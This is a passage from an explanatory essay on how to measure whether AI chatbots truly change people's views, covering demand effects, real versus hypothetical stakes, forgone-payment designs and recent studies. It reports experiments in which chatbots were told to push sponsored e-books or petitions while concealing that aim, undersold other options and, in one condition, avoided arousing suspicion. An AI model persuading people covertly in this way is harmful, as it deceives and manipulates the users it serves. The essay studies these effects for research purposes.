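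The largest test for opinions, *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018), repeated five published experiments with over 12,000 people. One tested whether Americans are less willing to attack a country developing nuclear weapons if it is a democracy. Telling participants the hypothesis did not make the effects larger. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people 25 cents for answers that supported it. On MTurk, this increased the effect of democracy by 14 percentage points, and a similar offer in an experiment about welfare had a borderline effect of 5 points. In samples from the survey company Qualtrics, the offer made no detectable difference.

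Inattention seems to be part of the reason, since many people could not pick the hypothesis from a list a few minutes after reading it. Helping the researcher is also difficult in this kind of experiment, because somebody who reads only about a democracy doesn't know how people who read about a dictatorship are answering. She has to work out which answer would widen the gap.

When a persuasion study asks for the same rating before and after the chat, participants can please the researchers much more easily, because they only have to move their answer in the direction the chatbot was pushing. Mummolo and Peterson's findings are therefore less reassuring about before-and-after ratings than about ordinary survey experiments.

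*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) comes somewhat closer, because one of its experiments tested an intervention meant to change attitudes towards a group. The other two used a dictator game and a moral dilemma. Among 2,254 people recruited through Prolific, learning the hypothesis changed what participants thought the researchers expected, but there was no evidence that it changed their choices, judgements or attitudes. Because participants were given information about the hypothesis, the result is comparable to those for the weak hints and provides little evidence about the effect of a personal request.

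In the most recent overall assessment, the 2026 review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt and colleagues conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects and that bounds work well where doubts remain. All three reviewers had helped to run the tests that used requests for favours, so they are partly judging their own work, but the other studies support their conclusion. However, persuasion researchers can't use some of the usual design techniques. Economists often make the hypothesis hard to guess by describing choices in abstract terms or showing each person only one condition, but when a chatbot spends ten minutes arguing for basic income, participants can tell which answer it favours.

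### Equal averages can hide unequal effects

If a dollar of real money doesn't make people much less eager to please, researchers may be tempted to save the dollar and ask for hypothetical bids. Several recent studies seem to support this, because they found similar average answers with and without real stakes. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, argues that they answer the wrong question. A study of AI influence needs to know how much the chatbot changed people's bids, and this can differ even when the averages are the same. Suppose the bids for the chocolate bar came out like this:

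| Stakes | Control group | Persuaded group | Average bid | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | $0.80 | $1.00 | $0.90 | $0.20 |
| Hypothetical | $0.70 | $1.10 | $0.90 | $0.40 |

Hypothetical bids double the apparent effect of the chatbot. A researcher who compared only the averages would miss this and conclude that real money is unnecessary.

Fitzgerald sets this out in an equation:

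Y = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃(D × S)

Y is the bid, D is 1 for people in the persuaded group, and S is 1 for people with hypothetical stakes. The difference in average bids between hypothetical and real stakes is β₂ plus β₃ times the share of people in the persuaded group. In the table, that is −10 cents plus half of 20 cents, which is zero. The error that hypothetical stakes introduce into the estimate of the chatbot's effect is β₃ alone, or 20 cents. Researchers have to randomise both the conversation and the stakes to estimate β₃.

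Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that had varied both the stakes and a treatment. In a dictator game, hypothetical stakes raised giving by 9 percentage points on average. They also made the effect of describing the choice as giving rather than taking about 10 points smaller, though this estimate is imprecise. In an experiment on buying yogurt, hypothetical stakes raised purchases by 18 points, but the effect of shopping in virtual reality changed by only 5 points, which could easily be due to chance. So the size of the bias in a treatment effect can't be inferred from the size of the bias in the averages.

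The most worrying example comes from a vaccination study by Campos-Mercade and colleagues, in which donation incentives lowered people's stated willingness to get vaccinated but raised actual vaccination. This happened even though people who said they would get vaccinated were much more likely to do so, which suggests that stated intentions were a good measure. A chatbot could plausibly produce a similar mismatch, for instance if its flattery had a larger effect on what people said they would pay than on what they paid.

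Testing for this in each new study would be expensive, because detecting a difference half as large as the main effect takes eight times as many participants, according to a calculation Fitzgerald cites. It is usually more practical to keep the stakes real but pay out on only a random selection of people or choices, as long as everyone knows this in advance. Fitzgerald recommends allowing this but notes that the evidence for it has the same gap, because most tests of random payment have also compared only averages.

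### When the chatbot makes the request

Researchers could add these hints to a study of AI persuasion. After the conversation, they would tell a random half of each group, persuaded and control, that they expected higher support for basic income, and tell the other half that they expected lower support. The earlier results suggest roughly what the bounds on the persuasion effect might be. Velez and colleagues' open chatbot moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. If weak hints opened a gap of 0.13 in each group, and people's unprompted answers lay in the middle of it, the bounds would run from 0.23 to 0.49. With strong hints and a gap of 0.6, they would run from −0.24 to 0.96, so the study could no longer rule out that the whole effect was politeness. These gaps come mostly from money games, and political opinions may be easier or harder to move.

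Weak hints may also fail here, because the method works only if the hint outweighs what participants already believe the researchers want. People who have just spent ten minutes with a chatbot arguing for basic income may reasonably assume that the researchers hope it succeeds, and one sentence to the contrary may not convince them. The lower bound would then be too high. Researchers can check whether the hint was believed by asking participants what they think the study is meant to find. They can also give a plausible reason for the expectation they state, as Mummolo and Peterson did in one of their surveys.

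Even good bounds account only for the wish to please the researcher. Suppose the chatbot ends the conversation by asking the woman to sign a petition, and she signs because refusing feels rude. The chatbot makes the same request of everyone in the persuaded group, whether the researcher hints at wanting more signatures or fewer, so both bounds include the effect of politeness towards the chatbot. An effect that persists under the strongest hints could therefore still come entirely from people obliging the chatbot.

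For many purposes, a measure should include the wish to please. de Quidt and colleagues point out that an experimenter sometimes stands in for a real authority. If a study is about how workers respond to incentives, part of their true response may come from what they think their employer wants, and removing that part would give the wrong answer. A chatbot's request is similar, so the woman's signature should count when measuring what the chatbot can get people to do, but not when measuring what they want.

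The strong hints are probably the better guide to how much an open request can achieve, since a chatbot that asks for a signature is more like a researcher asking for a favour than one with an unspoken hypothesis. But people may care less about pleasing a program than about pleasing a person, or may care more after a long and friendly conversation. Researchers can measure what the request adds by having the chatbot make the same arguments with and without it. This comparison doesn't measure how much people still answer out of politeness without the request, because the arguments already make clear which answer the chatbot favours. To reduce that politeness, researchers have to move the choice out of the conversation, for example by offering it later in what looks like an unrelated study.

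## Forgone payment experiments on political attitudes

Researchers can keep participants from noticing that a choice is part of a study by hiding it in the paperwork for paying them. *Political Identity* (Bursztyn, Callen and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that did this in Pakistan to find out how many men disliked the US government enough to turn down its money. In 2013, 1,152 men aged 18 to 35 came to rooms in three cities, received 300 rupees for coming, and filled in a personality questionnaire. Each man then opened an envelope offering a bonus. To get it, he had to tick a box beside a sentence that began "I gratefully thank the U.S. government for its generosity". If he ticked the other box, he gave up the bonus but kept his 300 rupees.

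The researchers randomly varied three things. The bonus was either 100 or 500 rupees, at a time when a manual worker earned about 400 to 500 rupees a day. The money came either from the US government or from the Lahore University of Management Sciences, a leading Pakistani university. And the form told some men that their choice would be private, while it led others to expect that the rest of the room would see it. These are the shares who refused:

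| Bonus and setting | US government's money | University's money | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rupees, private | 25.2% | 8.4% | 16.8 |
| 100 rupees, observed | 17.0% | 11.1% | 5.9 |
| 500 rupees, private | 9.7% | 5.6% | 4.1 |
| 500 rupees, observed | 14.8% | 9.7% | 5.1 |

A quarter of the men gave up about a fifth of a day's wage to avoid thanking the US government on a form that nobody else in the room would see.

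### Other reasons to refuse

Some of these men may dislike taking extra money from anybody. The university's offers help measure this, because thanking a Pakistani university should offend few people. In private, 8.4% refused its 100 rupees, so about 17 of the 25 percentage points seem to come from something specific to the US government.

The refusals could still reflect a dislike of all foreign governments. After the men had accepted or refused the bonus, the researchers asked for their views of the US and Japanese governments. Among those offered 100 rupees from the US government in private, 70% of the men who refused had a negative view of that government, compared with 15% of those who accepted. For the Japanese government, the figures were 17% and 13%. Some men may have criticised the United States to justify the choice they had just made. But if they disliked foreign governments in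 general, they had no obvious reason not to criticise Japan too.

A man might also refuse in order to look principled. If so, he should refuse more often when he expects an audience, but refusals of the small US bonus fell from 25.2% to 17.0% when men expected one. *Identifying Ideology* (Bursztyn, Callen and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, put the cost of refusing publicly at around 200 rupees. This estimate is uncertain because the drop is only just statistically significant after subtracting refusals of the university's money. With the larger bonus, more men refused when they expected an audience, though that difference could be chance. Still, there is no sign that men who refused in private did so to look principled.

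The men also did not seem to think they were joining a mass protest that might influence American policy. The researchers paid them for accurate guesses about how many others in the room had accepted, and the median guess among men who privately refused the small US bonus was 87%.

The wish to please the researcher probably lowers refusal rates here, because a man who is offered a bonus obliges the researcher by taking it. Bursztyn and colleagues make this argument, though they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for it in the second experiment. If they are right, the measured refusal rates are too low. That is a big advantage over studies where politeness inflates the effect, as it may when someone buys a chocolate bar to oblige somebody after a chatbot recommends it.

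Finally, the men seem to have weighed the money, since private refusals of the US bonus fell from 25.2% to 9.7% when it rose to 500 rupees. Many who refused the small sum would probably have taken the large one. At 500 rupees, the gap in refusals between the US government and the university was only 4.1 points, which could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that about one man in six would give up a fifth of a day's wage over the US government's involvement, but weak evidence that anybody would give up a whole day's wage.

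### The second experiment and party membership

In 2015, the researchers used a tablet to offer 611 men in Lahore 100 rupees of US government money at their homes. This time 34% refused. Each man's total payment included a random amount, so the surveyor couldn't tell whether the man had accepted the 100 rupees. The experiment didn't include a comparison offer from a university, so an unknown share of the 34% may have been unwilling to take money from anyone.

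A different team had asked the same men about their political parties in an earlier survey. A revised version of the 2014 paper reported that refusing the bonus predicted membership of Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf, a party that had campaigned against the American-led war on terror. *Political Identity* (Bursztyn, 2017), a registry entry filed after data collection, repeats this. The version published in 2020 moves the result to an appendix and calls the test "severely underpowered", because only about 4% of the men who received the offer, roughly 24 people, belonged to the party. It is therefore still unclear whether men who refuse the money in private also behave differently in politics.

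### A lower bound

A man who turns down 100 rupees shows that avoiding the thank-you is worth at least 100 rupees to him. Accepting the money is much weaker evidence of his views. The published figures imply that, among men offered the small US bonus in private, about four in ten of those who reported a negative view of the US government had just accepted its money. They may have needed it or thought that a tick on a form means nothing. Counting refusals therefore understates how many people hold a view, and the sum refused understates how much it matters to them.

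The experiment also can't show where the men's dislike came from, because only the offers were random. The men may have learned it from their parents, the news or their own experience of the war. Like a purchase, a refusal doesn't separate a person's beliefs from their tastes.

### Paying for correct answers

When a researcher pays for correct answers to factual questions, people can also give up money by answering wrongly. In American surveys, supporters of the president's party often describe the economy more favorably than opponents do. If correct answers are paid, a Republican who knows that unemployment has fallen under a Democratic president would lose money by saying that it has risen.

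*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) found that small payments for correct answers and for "don't know" sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Paying for "don't know" is useful because people who don't know the answer may otherwise guess in their party's favour. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) tested both payments and on-screen appeals for accuracy in two national surveys, and each significantly narrowed the partisan gap in answers about the economy. In American experiments of this kind over the past two decades, paying for correct answers has removed only about a third of the gap on average.

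Researchers disagree about what the payments change. People may know the truth but misreport it to support their party, until doing so means giving up too much money. Or they may answer carelessly, treating a question about unemployment as one about whether the president is any good, and the money makes them think harder. Prior and colleagues allow for both explanations, since they describe partisans as either having information less flattering to their party or being able to infer it. The appeals succeeded without offering money, which may suggest that people thought harder, although a direct request could also make them more honest. Paid participants may also be guessing which answer the researcher considers correct.

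Malka and Adelman (2022) argue in *Expressive Survey Responding* that there is only limited and ambiguous evidence that people deliberately give insincere answers on divisive topics. They also argue that people often use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for loyalties that hardly change. A Republican paid to admit that unemployment fell may start talking about prices instead, and she will still vote the same way.

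Whether people answer insincerely may depend on the topic. Graham and Yair (2023) conclude that people do so in some cases but not others, and that those who say the 2020 election was stolen from Donald Trump seem unusually sincere. Graham later paid people for correctly predicting economic outcomes, which they couldn't look up. This also produced no evidence of insincerity, according to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*.

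The same dispute would arise in a study of AI influence. Suppose the woman who talked to a chatbot about basic income repeats its claim that employment barely fell in a particular trial, then drops the claim when she is paid for accuracy. She may have repeated it to be agreeable, or she may never have thought about it carefully. Researchers could reveal the payment only after she has read the question and had time to think, so that the money still discourages lying but has less effect on how hard she thinks. Even then, if Malka and Adelman are right, she could drop the claim and still support basic income as much as before.

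### Debaters assigned to a side at random

The Pakistani men and the American partisans already held their views before the studies began, but competitive debaters are randomly assigned a side to argue. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions. The debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and then answered surveys before and after an hour-long debate.

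One motion, for example, regretted the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters estimated the probability of factual statements that would help one side, such as one about how many British people saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's border-free area. They also estimated the probability that the side proposing the motion would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms. Accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a cash prize:

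chance of winning = 1 − (R − r/100)²

Here r is the reported probability in percent, and R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A debater is most likely to win if she reports what she really believes.

Debaters also divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion, choosing from nine possible splits. The researchers then made the donations. These were the average gaps between the two sides, with positive numbers meaning that debaters favoured the side they had to argue:

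| Measure | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of helpful facts | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Probability that the proposing side wins elsewhere | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donation, in steps between splits | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The two sides held the same factual beliefs on average at the start of the competition, so the assignment very likely caused the gap. When debaters at the two online competitions answered their original factual questions again on the second day, the effect was still about 80% as large as just after the debates. More experienced debaters showed only about half as much bias about facts, but were just as biased about which side would win in other debates.

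Schwardmann and colleagues also raised the prize from €5 to €50 for some questions. The bias about facts did not shrink, and the bias about who would win shrank by an amount that could be chance. This is weak evidence that debaters believed their answers, because under the payment formula, as under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, small exaggerations barely reduce expected earnings. The expected reduction in the chance of winning is the square of the exaggeration, so overstating a probability by 4 percentage points reduces it by 0.04², or 0.16 percentage points. That is worth less than one cent with the €5 prize and 8 cents with the €50 prize. If each side exaggerated by about 4 points, which would be enough to produce the gap in factual beliefs, even the larger prize gave debaters little financial reason to answer accurately.

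The donations are weaker evidence of a change in what debaters wanted. The gap before the debate could have been chance, and although the gap afterwards was statistically significant, the increase between the two was not. Debaters were also dividing the researchers' money, so favouring one charity cost them nothing. The motions that changed factual beliefs most were not reliably the ones that changed donations most, so researchers can't substitute one measure for the other.

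These debaters were also persuading themselves by looking for arguments they would have to make in public. That is probably more like writing an essay with a chatbot's help than listening to one argue.

### Paying people to disown a view

To study AI influence, researchers could recruit people who oppose basic income and randomly assign each of them to a chat in which an AI argues for it or a chat about autumn. A week later, in a survey on another subject, they would offer a bonus for privately ticking "I am against a basic income". Participants who still oppose the policy can take the bonus without misstating their view, while those who now support it have to disown their new view or give up the money.

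Some people might refuse because they dislike selling their opinions. To measure this, the researchers would ask a random half of each group to tick "I am against changing the clocks twice a year" instead, after recruiting only people who agree with that too. The results might look like this:

| Sentence and bonus | Refusals after the persuasive chat | Refusals after the autumn chat | Difference in points |
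|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income, $1 | 22% | 8% | 14 |
| Clocks, $1 | 9% | 7% | 2 |
| Basic income, $5 | 11% | 5% | 6 |
| Clocks, $5 | 5% | 4% | 1 |

The persuasive chat raised refusals to disown basic income by 14 percentage points at $1, but it also raised refusals about clocks by 2 points, perhaps because it made people warier of being influenced. Subtracting this second increase leaves 12 points at $1, and the same calculation leaves 5 points at $5. So the chat gave about 12 in every 100 people a view they would give up at least $1 to avoid disowning, including about 5 who would give up at least $5.

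More people may have changed their minds than the difference in refusals suggests. If many Pakistani men with a low opinion of the US government would thank it in exchange for 100 rupees, people would probably set aside a view they picked up from a chatbot last week even more readily. Finding no difference in refusals would therefore be weak evidence that the chatbot changed nobody's mind.

The refusals need further checks. If the woman told the chatbot that it had convinced her, she may refuse the bonus because she doesn't want to contradict herself. To test this, researchers can have the chatbot ask only a random half of the persuaded group for their conclusions, and see whether the other half refuse less often. They could also correct the chatbot's false claims for some people before making the offer, as with the chocolate bar.

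Disguising the purpose of the bonus limits what else researchers can do. Offering a participant a list of ten different bonuses would reveal her minimum price more precisely, but it would also make it obvious that the researchers care about her opinion of basic income. So would hinting at what they expect, as studies that bound demand effects do. If she connects the offer to the chatbot, she may turn down the dollar to help the researchers show that the chatbot's arguments had a lasting effect, and her politeness would then inflate the result instead of shrinking it. Researchers should therefore ask everyone at the end what they thought the bonus was for.

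## A shopping experiment: keep the recommended book or take a dollar

Researchers can also offer people money in place of something an AI has just recommended. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 Americans choose a free e-book, most of them with a chatbot's help. They then asked participants whether they would rather have a dollar, and asked again after revealing which books the study had promoted. Persuasion by the chatbot strongly affected which book people chose, but had no clear effect on how many kept it. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuaded participants genuinely wanted their books, but the dollar offer can't establish that.

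### Five ways to promote a book

The participants all read e-books at least one or two days a week. They chose from 5,495 popular titles with an average price of $7.40. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books that each person saw "sponsored", meaning that the study promoted them, though no publisher was paying. Random selection meant that the sponsored books were no better on average than the others, so without any promotion about 20% of people should have chosen one. There were five conditions:

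- **Search:** a search page listed ten books at a time, with two sponsored books at the top and no labels.
- **Neutral chat:** a chatbot showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Persuasive chat:** the chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never mention the sponsorship.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label.
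- **Hidden persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without making them suspicious.

Each chat participant talked to one of five models, assigned at random: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or one of two Chinese models, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2. These were the main results:

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book over $1 | Change after disclosure, in points | Noticed any bias |
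|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 33.1% | −1.2 | 11.7% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 30.3% | −3.2 | 10.7% |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 37.6% | −5.2 | 22.3% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 38.7% | −5.0 | 39.9% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 38.2% | −5.2 | 14.6% |

The persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Chatting alone made little difference, since people chose sponsored books about as often with the neutral chatbot as with the search page. The warning and labels lowered the share by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models, but only about 80 people used each model in each condition. In the persuasive chat, the share ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5.

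The chatbots praised the sponsored books lavishly and undersold the others. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added more caveats to the other books or described them more flatly. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not randomise the tactics, but it suggests that many people chose the sponsored book partly because they had learned so little about the other four.

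### Who noticed

After the shopping task, a survey asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, towards which books. In the persuasive chat, 22.3% said they had noticed bias, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues score each participant by the share of named books that were sponsored, counting people who saw no bias as zero. The score averaged 17.9% for the persuasive chat, 35.1% with labels and 9.5% when the chatbot hid its aim, compared with about 3% for the search page and 4% for the neutral chat.

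Someone who doesn't realise the chatbot is pushing a book is unlikely to choose it to please the chatbot, so the low scores are some evidence against politeness. But a participant could easily notice that the chatbot recommended one book more strongly than the others, take this for honest advice and report no bias. Even in the labelled group, 60% reported no bias. Some had probably ignored the labels, and others may not consider openly labelled promotion biased.

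### What keeping the book shows

Salvi and colleagues chose $1 after a pilot in which almost everyone took the cash when it was $2. At $1, between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. The researchers argue that if the chatbot had only made people comply, those people would have readily given up their books for cash. They kept their books about as often as the other groups did, so the researchers infer that the models "generated genuine conviction".

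The argument is somewhat convincing. The offer came in a survey after the conversation had ended, so the wish to please the chatbot (s in the earlier model) should have been small. Keeping the book also meant giving up a dollar, whereas giving a high rating cost nothing. If most people in the persuasive chat had chosen their books out of politeness, they should have kept them much less often than people who used the search page, but they kept them 4.6 points more often.

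After collecting the data, the researchers found that they couldn't deliver the e-books, so they paid participants who had kept a book its retail price in cash. This can't have affected anyone's choices, because both participants and researchers had expected the books to arrive. If participants had known about the cash, hardly any would have taken $1 over a payment that averaged about $7 across the catalogue.

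But "conviction" is a strong word here. In every group, more than 60% gave up the book for a dollar, and the pilot suggests that few would have turned down two dollars. Yet the average survey answer about reading the book in the next month was slightly above "likely" in all five groups. Some people may have planned to take the dollar and borrow the book from a library. Others probably gave an optimistic answer with no money at stake. The dollar offer exposed this gap between answers and choices, which was about as wide after a search as after a persuasive chat.

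### Persuaded and unpersuaded people in one average

Each keep rate is an average over everyone in the group, including people the chatbot did not influence. In the persuasive chat, about 39% chose a book that wasn't sponsored. Judging by the search group, another 22% would have chosen a sponsored book anyway. That leaves about 39% whom persuasion moved to a sponsored book, and the other 61% dilute any loss of interest among them.

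A calculation that does not appear in Salvi and colleagues' paper shows how much this matters. Suppose that people normally keep their books 35% of the time, but that those whom the chatbot moved keep theirs only half as often, or 17.5% of the time. The average for the whole group then falls by

0.39 × 17.5 = 6.8 percentage points

With about 400 people in each group, a study would detect a fall of this size only about half the time, and less often after correcting for the ten comparisons between the five groups. It could therefore find "no significant difference" even if the people whose choices the chatbot changed were half as attached to their books. Salvi and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of about 10 points in the share choosing sponsored books. The keep rate would fall by 10 points only if the people whose choices the chatbot changed kept their books just 9%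 of the time or so.

*Replication of null results* warns that a study's failure to find an effect is more ambiguous when the study is less able to detect one. Even a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it one time in five.

However, Salvi and colleagues' results rule out a fall of 6.8 points. The share of books kept was an estimated 4.6 points higher in the persuasive chat than on the search page, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.7 points lower to 13.8 points higher, after correction for multiple comparisons. If the people whom the chatbot moved had kept only 17.5% of their books, everyone else in the persuasive chat would have had to keep about 50%, and no group in the study came close to that.

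A smaller loss of interest remains possible. A fall of 4.7 points in the average would mean that the people the chatbot moved kept their books about 12 points less often than they would have otherwise, for example 21% of the time instead of 33%. A fall that large is at the edge of what the data allow, and the best estimate is an increase.

To show that two groups are alike, researchers need a different kind of test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to choose the smallest difference that would matter and then check whether the data rule out differences at least that large in both directions. *Saying 'no' with confidence* recommends the same approach, because a measured effect is almost never exactly zero. If 5 points were the smallest difference that mattered, the results would rule out a fall of that size but not a rise. So they don't show that the keep rates were equal, but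 they make it unlikely that persuasion lowered the average by much.

Even 5 points may be too generous a limit, because a 5-point fall in the average could mean a 13-point fall among the people the chatbot influenced. To rule out a 5-point change among those people, researchers would have to rule out a change of about 2 points in the average. By a rough calculation, that would take about 10,000 people in each group.

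Salvi and colleagues do not report separate keep rates for sponsored and unsponsored books. Comparing those rates would help, but the result would be hard to interpret. People who follow a chatbot's advice may care less about which book they get, so they might have taken the dollar more often whatever they had chosen.

### The book she would otherwise have chosen

A bigger problem is that the dollar offer compares the book with cash. The chatbot's influence was on the choice between books. Consider three women who all choose a sponsored memoir in the persuasive chat, and who would all have chosen a particular thriller if they had used the search page:

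| | Value of the thriller to her | Value of the memoir to her | Memoir or $1 | Memoir or thriller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | $1.60 | $1.20 | Keeps the memoir | Swaps |
| Beth | $1.20 | $1.20 | Keeps the memoir | Doesn't mind |
| Carol | $1.20 | $1.60 | Keeps the memoir | Keeps the memoir |

All three turn down the dollar, but only Carol has come to prefer the memoir. Anna has lost 40 cents of value by following the chatbot. Beth likes both books equally and has sensibly avoided having to decide. If every participant were like Beth, the study would produce the same keep rate in every condition even though the chatbot had convinced no one.

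There may well have been many people like Beth. The books all came from lists of readers' favourites, and the chatbot picked the five that best matched each request, so those five were probably similar. People who used the persuasive chat were also about as confident that their book suited them as people who used the search page.

To tell these women apart, researchers could offer to exchange the memoir for the thriller, but they would need to know which book to offer. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, an earlier experiment, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by having people discuss only two Haruki Murakami novels with a chatbot, so anyone who chose *Norwegian Wood* had passed up *Kafka on the Shore*. However, the purchase was hypothetical, so the choice cost nothing.

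With a large catalogue, researchers could have everyone choose a book on the search page before the chat, then offer that book back afterwards. But people may want to stick with their first choice simply because they made it. Another option is to let participants exchange their book for any other book the chatbot showed them. Researchers could show a random half of participants the original catalogue descriptions before they decide. If more people swap in that half than in the other, the chatbot's dull descriptions had probably misled them about the other books. That would suggest that the chatbot had changed their beliefs more than their tastes.

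People tend to hold on to what they have, so keeping the memoir is weak evidence that Carol prefers it. *Consumption experience, choice experience and the endowment effect* (Humphrey, Lindsay and Starmer, 2017) describes experiments in which researchers randomly give people one of two items and offer to exchange it for the other. Most people decline, but about half should accept if they acted only on their tastes.

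Researchers can allow for this by making the same offer to the search group. Suppose that 10% of the search group swap their books and 23% of the persuasive chat group do. The extra 13 points are a third of the 39% whom the chatbot moved. The share who would prefer another book is probably higher, since some of them won't bother to swap. A small payment for swapping, such as 25 cents, would reduce this problem. Beth would take the money, while Carol, who values the memoir 40 cents more than the thriller, would refuse it. Anna would swap with or without the payment, so researchers would need both versions to distinguish her from Beth.

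Researchers can also make the original choice costly. All the books in Salvi and colleagues' study were free, so people gave up no money by choosing a sponsored one. Amit Zac and Michal Gal describe a different experiment in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. In it, 265 people had €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and kept whatever they didn't spend. Those who used a chatbot spent more than those who used ordinary search, and the difference averaged over €1 when the chatbot had instructions to steer them towards expensive products.

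So chatbots can influence choices even when people pay for the difference. But the higher spending doesn't show that people had come to value expensive clothes more. The chatbots in Zac and Gal's experiment also directed people to established brands, which tend to cost more, and these participants may have believed that a more expensive shirt would last longer. The products they bought had no better ratings from Amazon users than those the control group bought.

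### Asking again after disclosure

A post-disclosure choice is a choice offered again after the person learns how she was influenced. Salvi and colleagues told all participants the true purpose of the study and which books it had promoted, then repeated the dollar offer. This second answer determined the bonus, though participants presumably didn't know that when they gave the first. Here is how many people changed their minds:

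| Condition | Kept the book at first | Then switched to cash | Share of keepers who switched | Switched from cash to the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 133 | 10 | 8% | 5 |
| Neutral chat | 122 | 14 | 11% | 1 |
| Persuasive chat | 152 | 26 | 17% | 5 |
| Labelled persuasion | 155 | 23 | 15% | 3 |
| Hidden persuasion | 154 | 24 | 16% | 3 |

In the three persuasion groups, about five in six of the people who had kept their books kept them again at the second offer. Salvi and colleagues take this as further evidence of conviction, and it suggests that these people's interest didn't depend on thinking the chatbot was impartial. But the groups include people who had kept unsponsored books and learned nothing bad about them. If 61% of the books kept in the persuasive chat were sponsored, and only people with sponsored books switched, then 28% of the people with sponsored books gave them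 up. The second offer also came soon after the first, and repeating a recent answer is easier than reconsidering it.

People may have switched for several reasons. Some had probably believed the chatbot's praise and now trusted it less, which is a change in belief. Others may have liked the book as much as before but not wanted to reward an attempt to manipulate them. They would resemble Millgram's car salesman, who liked some extras but turned them down because of how he had come to like them. Salvi and colleagues favour this kind of explanation and call it reactance, the resistance people feel when somebody tries to control their choices.

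Disclosure also creates a new version of the demand effect. A researcher who tells a participant that a chatbot manipulated her, and then asks whether she still wants the book, hints fairly clearly that she might object. Keeping the book could make her feel gullible, and taking the dollar is an easy way to show independence. This pressure may reduce her interest in the book after disclosure, just as politeness to the chatbot may have inflated it before.

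Two results suggest that the disclosure itself caused part of the fall in the keep rate. The rate fell by 3.2 points after the neutral chat, although that chatbot hadn't tried to persuade anyone. The fall after the persuasive chat was only 2 points larger, a difference that could easily be chance. The rate also fell by 5 points in the labelled group, who already knew that the chatbot would promote certain books and had seen which ones. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these people hadn't taken in what the labels meant, and learned more from the later explanation, which presented the study as one about AI manipulation. But they may equally have inferred from that explanation how they were supposed to feel.

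Researchers could separate these possibilities by randomising what people hear before the second offer. One group would hear nothing new, which would show how many people change their answer just because they are asked again. A second group would be told in plain terms that the study had picked one book at random and instructed the chatbot to recommend it. A third would hear the same facts described as manipulation. The difference between the second and third groups would measure the pressure to object. People who had chosen unsponsored books would provide another check. If they also switched to cash after hearing about manipulation, they would be reacting to the study rather than to anything they had learned about their book.

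## Experiments with donations, petitions and paid decisions

The e-book study let people choose something for themselves. In four other studies from 2026, people talked with an AI and could then sign a real petition, give money to charity or make other decisions that could affect their pay. Chatbots instructed to seek signatures or donations got many of them. A chatbot that only gave advice did not raise donations, although people found it far more convincing than human advisers. Extra signatures and donations don't necessarily mean that people's preferences have changed, since a chatbot can also get people to act on views they already hold or to go along with a request.

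### Signing real petitions

In the petition study mentioned earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. They randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. An AI then talked with them for about seven minutes, with instructions to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. A control group talked with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling.

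Everyone could then sign the petition by entering their name and email address on a separate page and agreeing to receive emails from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. The persuasive chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Signing is free, but it takes a little time and brings unwanted emails, so it is harder to do out of politeness than ticking "agree".

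The first experiment included three more measures:

- **Donating a bonus:** participants could give the organisation any part of a bonus of £0.50, £1, £2 or £4. The persuasive chat raised donations by 8p on average, or 4.9% of the bonus.
- **Clicking:** each click on the screen raised 3p for the organisation, up to 100 clicks. The chat added 2.3 clicks, worth about 7p. This effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.
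- **Switching charities:** participants could leave the money they had raised with the organisation or redirect it to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The chat raised the share who left it by 11.3 points.

An average increase of 8p is hard to interpret. Mild politeness would be enough to explain everybody giving 8p more, but it would be a much less likely reason for one person in twenty to give away a whole bonus of up to £4. The effect rose to 12p among people with a bonus of £2 or £4, but that is still only about 4% of what they had.

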